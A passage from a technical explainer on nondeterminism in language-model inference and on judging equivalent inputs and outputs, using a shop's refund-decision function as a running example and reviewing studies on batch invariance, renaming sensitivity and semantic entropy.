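So rounding often changes the text but rarely changes the answer. Of the problems whose text changed, only about one in 25 or 30 also got a different answer. Accuracy also hardly changed. Qwen scored between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the 33 changes.

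How much a 2.5% rate matters depends on what the caller does with the answer. If `decide_refund` behaved the same way, about 25 requests in every thousand would get a different decision under at least one of three loads, so whether those customers got refunds would depend on how many other people were using the server. The rate for refunds could be higher, because GSM8K is easy for both models and more answers could change on a task with more borderline cases. It could also be lower, because a function that goes straight to its decision generates fewer tokens in which the output could diverge.

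### What determinism costs

Early batch-invariant servers were slower than normal ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement. Later that month, LMSYS reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to about 34%, but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

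Researchers have since found ways to avoid much of this slowdown. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens at full speed, then checks them before the user sees them. The check recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens in a batch that always has the same shape, so its rounding never varies. If a token differs, the server replaces it with the checked version, discards everything after it and continues from there.

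Because the check is separate, developers can ask for it on only some requests. With eleven requests running, one of which had to be deterministic, SGLang's deterministic mode cut output from 931 tokens per second to about 415, while LLM-42 cut it only to 911. Chu and colleagues narrow the check further, to steps where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Those made up 15% and 19% of steps on two models, but almost half on a third model, which was trained to reason at length.

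CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the shape of the computation constant. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches that it always pads to the same size, 256 in their tests. It produced 15% to 324% more output per second than a batch-invariant server. But padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With only one active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant server once the padded size passed 64. It suits large jobs that keep every batch full, but would be a poor fit for a refund service that gets few requests overnight.

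Detent, from Xin and colleagues, keeps most of the fast routines and fixes the few values through which the batch affects which routine is chosen. An automatic search finds those values and tunes them to the expected traffic before the server starts. Averaged over each type of workload, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. On live traffic, Detent was faster than LLM-42 even when only 2% of requests needed LLM-42's checks. On long documents processed offline, LLM-42 was slightly faster when no more than 20% of requests needed the checks.

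Detent's slowdown is small only when the traffic matches what its operators tuned it for. In the worst mismatch, responses took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings. Retuning the server can also change the bits of its results, so it may no longer reproduce old answers. Even so, for a company that runs its own model, speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid determinism.

### What users of hosted models can control

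The shop doesn't run its own model, so it depends on the controls its provider offers. Google doesn't guarantee that the same seed will give the same output, and requests to Claude Fable 5.2 should omit the temperature. According to Joshi and colleagues, as of 2024 OpenAI offered a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that helped developers notice changes to the system behind the model. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" results.

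The batch in which a request is processed can change the probabilities even when the seed and temperature are fixed. A changed fingerprint may show that the provider has changed its system, but fingerprints don't track server load. Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. The shop should therefore assume that the text will vary, and measure how often the parsed decision changes when it repeats a request.

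The software can make repeated answers identical by *caching*, storing each answer and returning the stored copy when the same input comes back. This needs no help from the provider. But the first answer may have been a poor one produced by chance, and the cache will return it until someone deletes it. With a deterministic model, a fresh call would give the same answer as the stored one, so the cache would save time and money without affecting anyone's decision.

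### What determinism is good for

Determinism helps most directly with debugging. Suppose a customer complains about a denial, and the developers send the stored prompt again and get an approval. They can't tell whether they fixed something, the provider changed something, or the function's output varies from run to run. If the function were deterministic and they had held everything else fixed, the denial would come back every time, and they could remove parts of the prompt one by one until the denial disappeared. Gond and colleagues add that determinism helps engineers find faults that appear only in certain batches.

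Determinism also makes *regression tests* easier, which developers rerun after each change to check that old behaviour still works. When a deterministic function gives a new output for the same input, the prompt, model or system must have changed. The test can still fail because of a harmless change in wording, so developers would usually compare decisions as well as text.

A log records what the function returned, and determinism gives an auditor a way to check that log. Xin and colleagues note that anyone with the same deployment and settings can rerun a request and compare the output bit for bit. A customer of an AI company could, in principle, have an outsider confirm that an answer came from the model the company said it used.

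The most technical use is *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another recomputes each token's probability to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, the effect on training is as if a slightly different model had written the answers. Xin and colleagues found that with ordinary software the two programs agreed exactly on only 1% to 48% of tokens.

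This can ruin a training run. In one of their experiments, the average score fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps, and accuracy on a mathematics competition dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With identical rounding in both programs, the score rose to 0.843. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a statistical correction for the mismatch kept training stable without identical rounding.

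### The case against making determinism the goal

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism as a bug that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues think this misrepresents how language models work. They argue that a model computes a probability for every possible answer, and that a system returning one fixed answer per prompt hides the others. They accept determinism for debugging, regression tests and reinforcement learning, but object to making it the default for running or evaluating models. They prefer stable frequencies, so that a 60–30 split between two answers stays the same from day to day, and answers that keep their meaning when the wording varies.

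Temperature zero hides how close `decide_refund` was to giving a different answer. A request with a 60–30 probability split between "approve" and the next most likely answer returns "approve" every time, and so does one with a 99–1 split. The first is a borderline case that a member of staff should perhaps see, but perfect agreement between repeats makes it look as safe as the second. Since most providers don't reveal full token probabilities, sampling the same request several times at a higher temperature may be the only way to tell the two apart, if the provider allows it.

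The same reasoning applies to safety tests. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a user who tries the prompt sixteen times has about a 15% chance of seeing one, but a single test at temperature zero would probably find none. This is a good reason to test a product with the settings its users will have, though not much of a reason to want the product's output to vary.

The experiments by Joshi and colleagues are less convincing. Most of them compare one answer at temperature zero with several answers at temperature 0.7. On a test of recognising sentiment and sarcasm, for example, a majority vote over sixteen sampled answers was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate for most models. But this changes both the temperature and the number of answers, and sixteen answers cost more than one. None of these comparisons tests the change that Thinking Machines Lab proposed,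 which is to use a batch-invariant server instead of an ordinary one. Xin and colleagues compared the two kinds of server on GSM8K and found about the same accuracy.

In another experiment, models wrote summaries that had to follow instructions about length, content and style. A Llama 3 model's success rate rose from 48% to 64% when it had eight attempts instead of one. However, the researchers used the same scores to choose the best of the eight attempts and to decide whether it had succeeded, so part of the gain comes from the method itself. One of those scores also relied on a reference summary written by a person, which a real application wouldn't have. The 16-point gain also doesn't match the caption of the accompanying graph, which gives a gain of 10 to 13 points for that model.

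The results look unfinished in other ways too. The graph of accuracy against the number of samples is labelled "Placeholder", and the caption to the table of safety results refers to "our simulations". The argument about hidden answers doesn't depend on these numbers, but nobody should quote them as measurements.

The larger problem is that Joshi and colleagues equate deterministic inference with temperature zero. A server with seeds and batch invariance can produce sixteen different answers from sixteen seeds and reproduce them all the next day. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1, and every one replayed bit for bit in different batches. Developers can therefore study the whole range of a model's answers and still reproduce each one.

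Joshi and colleagues offer majority voting as an alternative to determinism, but it also makes the final answer more repeatable. Suppose a model picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. A vote over nine samples picks it 73% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98% of the time. With 101 samples, the function would return the same answer on nearly every call, at about a hundred times the price of a single sample.

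One of their objections still holds, which is that a deterministic system makes an exploit repeatable. If a customer found wording that won an undeserved refund, a deterministic `decide_refund` would grant the refund every time it received exactly the same prompt. Randomness is a weak defence, though, because the customer could keep trying. The order number isn't designed to prevent this either, because it isn't supposed to affect the decision, although it still may in a deterministic function.

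## Equivalent inputs: which changes should leave the answer alone

Determinism concerns identical inputs. Few of the shop's customers send identical messages, so its developers also need to know which differences between inputs should not change the decision. Two inputs are *equivalent* if they differ only in ways that must not change the answer under the task's specification. A test that sends the same input again is a *repeat*, and one that sends a different but equivalent input is a *variant*.

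Whether two inputs are equivalent depends on the task. The order number is an *irrelevant field* for `decide_refund` because the shop specifies that it must not affect the decision, so changing order 48213 to 48214 gives an equivalent input. A function that tracks parcels uses the number to identify the parcel, so the same change can change the correct answer.

A customer whose kettle arrived cracked and a customer whose parcel never came should both get "approve", but for different reasons, so their messages aren't equivalent. Developers can call two inputs equivalent without knowing the right answer. They might disagree about whether a scratched kettle counts as damaged and still agree that the order number shouldn't affect the decision.

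Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, put the requirement in a formula. They divide an input *x* into relevant and irrelevant features, and ask that a function *f* satisfy

f(x) = f(O(x))

for every edit *O* that changes only irrelevant features. The difficulty lies in sorting the features. Basu and Chakraborty count the credentials of a source as irrelevant, so an investment recommendation shouldn't change when the tip comes from "a retail investor blog" rather than "JP Morgan's top analyst". Plenty of investors would disagree.

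### Why similar text is not enough

Two inputs are equivalent if they call for the same decision, even if their texts differ widely. "The base has a crack in it" and "It came broken underneath" are equivalent in this sense, though they share almost no words. Similar texts can call for different decisions, as with "The kettle arrived with a cracked base" and "The kettle arrived without a cracked base", which differ by three letters.

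Comparing embeddings doesn't solve the problem. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with related content tend to get similar lists. The two messages about cracked bases may well have similar embeddings, because both are about kettles, deliveries and cracks and the calculation doesn't take the shop's refund policy into account.

Embeddings can also differ when nothing relevant has changed. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer programs, where equivalence is unusually clear because consistently renaming a program's own variables doesn't change what it does. They used embeddings to search for the program that matched a description. Each search scored one divided by the right program's position in the results, and they averaged these scores. A commercial embedding model, Text-embedding-3, averaged 91.5 out of 100 with the original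 names, 72.2 with neutral names such as `var0`, and 47.2 with names borrowed from an unrelated program.

Ordinary language has no such exact rule, so people have to judge whether two inputs are equivalent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used physicians' judgments in a study of decisions about whether patients should look after themselves, see a clinician or have a test. The researchers rewrote the cases. Because a rewrite might accidentally change something clinically important, they repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians made the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. On these cases, the physicians' performance changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models' still fell substantially.

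The shop could do the same by showing the two versions of a message to different members of its refund staff. This is slow, and the majority answer can stay the same even if the difference sways a few people, but it tests equivalence against the judgement the function is supposed to reproduce.

### Kinds of change in a refund request

The table lists changes that should normally leave the shop's decision alone, with cases where a similar change would matter to some task.

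| Kind of change | Equivalent for `decide_refund` | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque identifier | Order 48213 becomes 48214 | The number contains information, such as the purchase date |
| Personal name | "Maria" signs the message instead of "Oliver" | The name has to match the one on the order |
| Field order | The customer number comes before the order number | The order of the fields shows which event happened first |
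| Date format | "3 October 2026" becomes "2026-10-03" | "03/10/2026" means 10 March to an American reader |
| Number format | "£1,200" becomes "£1200" | "1.200" means twelve hundred in German |
| Whitespace | A blank line appears between two sentences | Indentation is part of the meaning, as in Python code |
| Paraphrase | "The base is cracked" becomes "There's a crack in the base" | "The base may be cracked" expresses doubt |
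| Extra text | The customer adds that the kettle was a present | The customer adds that they dropped it |

The list needs reviewing whenever the refund policy changes. The shop currently has no time limit on refunds, so even changing the delivery date gives an equivalent input. If the shop introduced a 30-day limit, the date would matter, and only changes to its format would leave the input equivalent.

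Some changes are not strictly neutral but are small enough to ignore. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) rounded their input data from 15 decimal places to 10 and treated the two versions as the same task. That is reasonable because they report their results to four places, but it would be a mistake in a program that needed the eleventh decimal place.

### Hard cases

Some order numbers encode a date. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) explain in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* that UUIDv7, a standard identifier format, begins with the time of creation. If the shop used such numbers and had a 30-day limit, the order number would contain evidence relevant to the decision. To keep the order number irrelevant, the developers should then pass the purchase date in its own field and specify that the function must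 take it from there.

They also need to choose replacement order numbers carefully. A random one might imply that the customer placed the order after complaining about it, and the model could reasonably react to that contradiction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, had a similar problem with hospital records when they replaced postcodes with random digits but kept the states, so a postcode might not match its state. For the shop, an order number from the same day would be safer.

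Suppose a customer writes in English and signs the message "Jürgen". The name is irrelevant if the specification requires the decision to be explained in the language of the message. But if it requires the customer's preferred language, and the function has no other information about that preference, the name is weak evidence for German. The shop can't treat two names as equivalent until it chooses between these rules. A separate language field would remove the problem.

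Names signal gender too. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) told three models to label only what a text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise. In texts with no other clue, all three often inferred gender from the name. Wang and Song count this as an error, although some readers would say that "Maria" clearly implies a woman. Their main results exclude gender.

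In code, a name may be the only record of what the programmer intended. Suppose a function called `total_with_tax` omits the tax. Renaming it `f` throughout the program gives an equivalent input for a tool that predicts the program's output, but not for one that looks for bugs, because the old name was the only evidence that the function should add tax. Shen and colleagues kept the names of functions defined outside the code they showed the model, because the model couldn't see what those functions did.

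Renaming can also distort the marking. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models that write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how software systems should behave. Renaming lowered correctness by 4.9 percentage points on tasks the models hadn't seen in training. But some tasks were marked by checking for random names that no model could know. In one comparison, renaming lowered correctness by 4.2 points when answers were marked by name, but by only 1.3 points when they were marked by behaviour, and the smaller drop might be chance.

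Two edits that each leave the correct answer unchanged can change it when combined. Suppose a customer writes, "The kettle arrived with a cracked base. It was broken when I opened the box. Please refund me." Deleting either of the first two sentences leaves a valid claim, but deleting both leaves only "Please refund me", which the shop's policy is to escalate. Renaming can cause the same problem. In "The kettle is fine but the toaster is broken", a test could replace either product with "item A", but replacing both makes the message contradict itself. Developers who combine edits therefore need to check the final text, even if they have approved each edit separately.

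### Why a model can react to an order number

A model receives an order number as one or more tokens. The number 48213 might become "482" and "13", in which case 48214 would become "482" and "14". The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings for "13" and "14" differ, reflecting the different contexts in which the two tokens appeared in the training text.

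The model computes its answer from all the tokens in the input, and nothing in its design marks any of them as irrelevant. If it has learned in training to ignore order numbers in most contexts, it will usually ignore them, but this isn't guaranteed.

A guarantee requires a different design. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) built a model for logic problems that is unaffected by variable names. It processes a separate copy of the input for each variable. In each copy, that variable gets one standard embedding and all the other variables share a second. The model applies the same rules to every copy and combines the copies by averaging, so renaming the variables only changes the order of the copies. Işık and Li prove that the answer stays the same apart from the new names, and their test results are consistent with the proof.

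This works because someone gives the model a list of interchangeable symbols. A general-purpose model has no such list, and the same token may be an order number in one prompt and a price in the next. The approach also needs more computation for each extra symbol, and Işık and Li tested it with at most ten.

Işık and Li also gave GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, logical formulas and asked for true or false values that would make each formula true. It was right 99.73% of the time. They then renamed the variables in every possible way, undid the renaming in the answers, and counted how many different answers remained. Formulas with five variables allow 120 renamings, and on average nearly every one led to a different answer. Many formulas have several correct solutions, so different answers could still be right. Some of the variation may also be randomness, because the test never repeated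 the same input.

A field's position may affect the answer, as well as its content. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly Llama-3-8B, a small open model, weighted different parts of its prompt while producing a number. It gave more weight to examples near the beginning and end than to those in the middle, and did the same with the fields within each example. When the researchers shuffled the fields, the extra weight went to whichever fields now came first or last. This evidence is indirect, because a large weight doesn't prove that a field changed the result.

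Models that reason before answering can use an identifier more directly, by doing arithmetic on it. Ezaki and colleagues asked copies of a model to choose independently whether to participate in an activity, so that about a third would. Each prompt contained a long random identifier called `agent_id`. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models tended to participate when the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its possible range. Three of the tested models also ran without reasoning, and in those runs they did not follow this rule.

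The rule failed with UUIDv7 identifiers. Their leading digits come from the date, so identifiers generated at present all fall in the bottom 1% of the range. As a result, GPT-6 Sol participated 95% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 93%, instead of a third of the time.

Renaming the `agent_id` field to `record_id` made two models follow the threshold rule much less closely. Ezaki and colleagues measured how much more often a model participated when the rule called for it than when it didn't. After the renaming, this difference fell from 84 percentage points to 38 for GPT-6 Sol and from 94 to 25 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

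The identifier was useful in this task because copies with otherwise identical prompts had to make different choices. It has no such use in a refund decision. But the experiment shows that recent models can use a meaningless-looking field as a decision rule, and that a developer can strengthen or weaken the effect by renaming the field.

### Renaming and reordering in data and code

To test the effect of irrelevant changes, Liu and colleagues generated data in which one number was a weighted sum of ten others plus a little noise, and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict that number for 1,000 new cases. The model saw 10, 20 or 500 worked examples in its prompt, or received extra training on 4,000. They then renamed the variables from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on, or shuffled their order. Neither change would affect the predictions of linear regression, the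 standard method for such data.

This table shows how much the model's average error changed, for ten variables drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution or from a lopsided exponential one:

| Examples | New names, normal | New names, exponential | New order, normal | New order, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in the prompt | 26% | 82% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 20 in the prompt | 28% | 40% | 0.1% | 8.6% |
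| 500 in the prompt | 29% | 6% | 12% | 11% |
| 4,000 in extra training | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The percentages ignore direction, so a change may be an improvement. If the 82% was an increase, the average error rose from 0.87 to about 1.59, which is no better than always guessing the mean. The model was already poor at this task, since linear regression had an error of only 0.08.

Liu and colleagues also ran each setting a second time with nothing changed. In all but two settings, predictions differed significantly more after an irrelevant change than between identical runs. Llama-3-8B was deterministic, giving exactly the same predictions when they repeated a prompt, but its error changed by up to 10% when they altered how the data was presented.

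Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore an irrelevant feature helped only partly. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of ten worked examples, the error changed by 69%. Adding a sentence saying the examples were in no particular order reduced this change to 44%. With 500 examples, the same sentence increased the change from 2% to 6%.

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that the accuracy of the models of the time could depend on details of prompt formatting such as separators, spacing and capital letters. Liu and colleagues similarly found that changing the format of their data from sentences to JSON altered the error of the specially trained GPT-4o-mini by 24% on normal data.

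Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, found that an average can hide many individual changes. Aditi asked two small open models to write assertions, which are conditions a chip must satisfy, in SystemVerilog, a language for designing and checking computer chips. The assertions were for 40 short designs, covering 295 separate behaviours. Aditi then replaced every name with a neutral one such as `id_000` and asked again, always taking the most likely token.

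| Model | Correct with original names | Became wrong | Became right | Correct with neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 206 (69.8%) | 21 | 18 | 203 (68.8%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 159 (53.9%) | 31 | 60 | 188 (63.7%) |

After renaming, Qwen got wrong 10.2% of the behaviours it had previously got right, and DeepSeek got wrong 19.5% of those it had got right. Yet Qwen's overall accuracy barely fell, and DeepSeek's rose by almost ten percentage points.

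With only 40 designs, the estimates are rough, and the 19.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Redundant brackets, such as `(a)` for `a`, were a worse problem than names. Adding them broke 21.8% of Qwen's correct behaviours and 27.0% of DeepSeek's.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether misleading names bias a model towards the meaning they suggest. They showed four models a piece of code with two descriptions, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time, both with the original names and with neutral ones. When the names came from the program that the wrong description described, it chose correctly only 76% of the time. The other three models' accuracy fell by between 20 and 40 percentage points. So the models followed the misleading names at least some of the time, even though renaming hadn't changed what the code did.

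Names mattered much less when the code made the answer clear. In another test, Shen and colleagues asked models what type of value a variable held, such as a number or a piece of text, using 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding lines. Giving these variables neutral or misleading names changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Their paper appeared in September 2026, but they tested older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.

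### When the name supplies the answer

A model that knows about the things named in a question may answer from that knowledge instead of from the input. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) looked for this in CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that each include the probabilities needed to answer them. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 and left the numbers unchanged.

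On questions about what would happen if someone changed one of the variables, five small models fell from 61.8% correct to 54.2%. Nine large open models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%, so size hardly helped. The small models lost nothing on questions that were already about made-up words, which suggests they had answered part of the original test from what they knew about smoking and cancer. Guessing would score 50%, so they did little better than chance without that knowledge.

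Yu and Zhou didn't test closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of their renamed questions are also faulty. One describes people who "drink coffee" and then asks about "X2 coffee", because the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink".

They report much larger losses, of 27 to 30 points, on a second set of questions called CRASS, in which they replaced every noun. These questions rely on common sense instead of stated probabilities, so a person might not be able to answer them without the nouns either. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how models handle irrelevant changes.

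The same doubt applies to a result from Yang and colleagues, who tested four recent commercial models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on correcting errors in business records. In a table of films, 190 entries listed three consecutive years instead of one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the right year for 91% of the real films. When Yang and colleagues replaced the titles with invented ones, it picked the right year for 18%, although the entries still listed the same three years. The other three models showed the same pattern.

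Always choosing the middle year would have given the correct answer for 167 of the 190 films. But the prompt didn't mention this rule, and nobody can look up when an invented film came out. Removing the real title took away useful information, which changed the task. Still, the result suggests that a function tested on famous products may do worse on a company's own obscure ones.

Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using a table of beers. Some entries had the city and state run together in one field, and a model could separate them without knowing anything about the brewery. Replacing the real names with invented ones made no significant difference to seven of the eight models tested. The recent model Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, repairing 122 of 127 cities with real names but only 82 when the names were meaningless syllables.

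### Names and irrelevant details in decisions about people

Basu and Chakraborty tested decisions more like the shop's. They gave eleven models invented cases in ten fields, including insurance claims and customer service, and changed one supposedly irrelevant feature at a time. Swapping names and other signs of race or gender changed 2.2% of decisions. Changing a source's credentials changed 5.8%, and rewording a statistic, for example from "95% survived" to "5% died", changed 5.0%.

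As a baseline, the study altered only punctuation or a single synonym in 300 other cases, and about 5% of the decisions changed. Changing names therefore affected fewer decisions than these trivial edits did, and the averages for credentials and rewording were barely higher than 5%. In finance, however, rewording changed 20.4% of investment recommendations, and new credentials changed 22.6%. Credentials may be relevant to a recommendation, but that doubt doesn't apply to the rewording, which left the figures the same.

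The 5% is also interesting, because changing a comma produces an equivalent input too. It combines random variation between runs with sensitivity to small edits, and this test can't separate the two. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were recent when the paper appeared in March 2026 but have since been replaced.

Medical studies report larger effects, but in medicine it is harder to say which details are irrelevant. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added six descriptions of the patient's background to 150 exam questions and compared six models' answers with and without them. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Some of these changes could be justified, since a patient's background can affect which illness is likely. No clinician checked the results. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026)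 reports that clinically unimportant details significantly shifted four models' estimates of whether invented patients would need hospital treatment.

Models are sometimes better than people at ignoring irrelevant changes. *Judge AI* (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which human judges had decided a war crimes case. Some versions of the case made the defendant more sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. This influenced the human judges but not GPT-4o, and further tests on many other models mostly gave the same result as GPT-4o.

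The best evidence on how recent models handle names comes from Wang and Song. In October 2026 they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts about ordinary people, some of whom shared a name with one of 995 famous people. For comparison, they used the same texts with invented names. If a text said that someone with a film star's name was a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model gave the star's details instead.

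When the text didn't mention an occupation, Claude and Gemini correctly answered that they couldn't tell, whatever the name. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17% of cases and never did so for the invented names. Almost all the details it added were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not have revealed the mistake. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project raised the rate from 17% to about 26%.

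Irrelevant text affected the same model. Wang and Song asked models to score a job applicant's leadership from one to ten, based only on a short note. Adding that the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score by 0.19 when the note contained little else, and lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores hardly moved, mostly because it gave nearly every applicant a five.

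Changing fictional characters' names can also affect recent models' performance. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models could recognise insincere politeness in scenes, and replaced the characters' names while keeping their ranks, relationships and dialogue. The scores of four models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. The researchers had already removed 17 of 525 questions because they depended on the names or because the researchers couldn't otherwise settle them, so missing information should explain little of the drop.

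None of these experiments varied order numbers in refund requests, and none tested Claude Fable 5.2. Names had the least effect when the input stated the answer plainly, and GPT-5.6 Luna relied on them when the text didn't give the answer. These results suggest that the shop should first check vague requests such as "I'm not happy with this kettle", which the function should pass to staff under the shop's policy. A customer's name is less likely to affect the answer when the request says "The kettle arrived with a cracked base".

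## Equivalent outputs: when differently worded answers mean the same

After sending two equivalent inputs, the shop's developers need to know whether the two outputs give the same answer. Two outputs are *equivalent* if the caller takes the same action after either one and the user learns the same facts. Tone, length and word order can differ. Equivalent outputs can both be wrong. For example, two customers with broken kettles might get the same mistaken denial.

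Under this definition, equivalence depends on how each part of the output is used. When `decide_refund` approves a refund, the shop's code pays it and ignores the reason, so two approvals are equivalent whatever their reasons. When it denies a refund, the customer receives the reason. "You changed your mind" and "You didn't show that the fault was there on delivery" are not equivalent, because the second might prompt the customer to send a photo.

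*Edit Recommendation* (2026) uses a similar test for models that predict which edit a user will ask for next. A prediction matches the user's actual request if both would produce the same edit, even if they are worded differently.

### Comparing one field at a time

Suppose the shop starts paying partial refunds and showing every customer the reason for the decision. The developers add an amount and a list of items to the schema, and compare two outputs like this:

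```python
def equivalent(a, b):
    return (
        a.decision == b.decision
        and abs(a.amount - b.amount) <= Decimal("0.01")
        and set(a.items) == set(b.items)
        and same_meaning(a.reason, b.reason)
    )
```

The decision needs an exact match because the caller branches on it. The amount may differ by one penny, since a partial refund can round up or down and the shop accepts either. The order of the items is irrelevant, so the code compares them as sets. Sets also ignore repeats, so if customers can return two kettles at once, the code should compare quantities too. Only the reason needs to be compared by meaning.

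Developers should state the numerical tolerance even when a model compares the answers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 marked claims as false if they contained any rounded number, until the researchers changed its prompt to allow small differences. The grading prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives 6.69 for 6.7 as an example of an acceptable match.

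### Normalising and parsing

The simplest way to compare two outputs is to convert both to a standard form and check whether the results are identical. The code might trim spaces, change capitals to lower case, put dates and prices into one format, and then extract the fields. This correctly matches "escalate To staff" with "escalate to staff", and "£20" with "20.00 GBP".

Normalising fails when it removes something meaningful. If the code strips all punctuation, "£20.50" and "£2,050" both become "2050". Extracting a decision from free text is even riskier, because a parser that looks for the first decision word would read "I can't approve this refund" as an approval.

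These mistakes are at least repeatable, so a developer who finds one can fix it. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) limits its experiments to tasks where code can decide whether two answers are equivalent, such as multiple-choice questions and mathematics. The shop could similarly replace the free-text reason with a short list of codes, such as "damaged" and "changed_mind", and send customers a fixed sentence for each. It would then have no wording to compare, though its replies would be less personal.

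### Comparing what the outputs do

When a function returns a program or a database query, developers can compare two outputs by running each on its own copy of the same test database and checking whether the results match. For example, the conditions `total > 100` and `100 < total` select the same orders, so this method treats them as equivalent.

Comparing results would also treat `total > 100` and `total >= 100` as equivalent if the test database had no order for exactly £100. Matching results show only that two programs agree on the data the developers tried. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a few cases in which a model correctly rejected a faulty program that had passed its tests.

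If the outputs change data, the developers can compare the resulting databases, ignoring details such as timestamps. This would show if one output paid a refund twice, but would miss an extra email to the customer unless the database recorded it.

### Entailment in both directions

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. They use a fairly small model trained to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The code runs the model once in each direction and accepts the pair only if both results are entailment.

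"We will refund you within 30 days" and "Expect your money back in thirty days or less" entail each other, so the method should accept them as equivalent. It should reject the pair "We will refund you within 30 days" and "We will refund you after 30 days" because neither entails the other.

The model also needs the context. In the refund log, call 1 gave the reason "The kettle arrived damaged" and call 3 gave "The base was cracked on delivery, so a refund is due". A kettle can arrive damaged without a cracked base, so the first reason entails the second only when read with the customer's message, which mentions no other damage. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before comparing them.

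They developed this comparison as a step in calculating *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and adds up the probabilities in each group. It then computes

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of group *c*. In one of their examples, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers, but 0.33 once the first two are in one group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used high values to find questions on which a model was likely to make up an answer.

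Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment step against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. It was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The method did worse in a more recent test by McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), reported in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. GPT-4o-mini answered 131 questions 100 times each, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. For questions where the person put all 100 answers in one group, two versions of the entailment method separated 20% and 11% of the pairs.

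Entailment often separates equivalent answers because one contains extra detail. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, although the exact day probably didn't matter. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gave the year he published his book. An entailment model gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29 out of 1.

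For short factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule and accepted a pair if at least one text entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That would suit the question about Darwin, but not the shop. "We will refund you within 30 days" entails "We will refund you", and the two don't contradict each other, so the looser rule would accept them as equivalent even though only the first gives a deadline.

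Entailment models also accept some pairs they should reject. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used one to group short answers to factual questions. In an audit of 200 pairs the model had grouped together, 8% were clearly wrong.

### Why similarity scores miss a reversed promise

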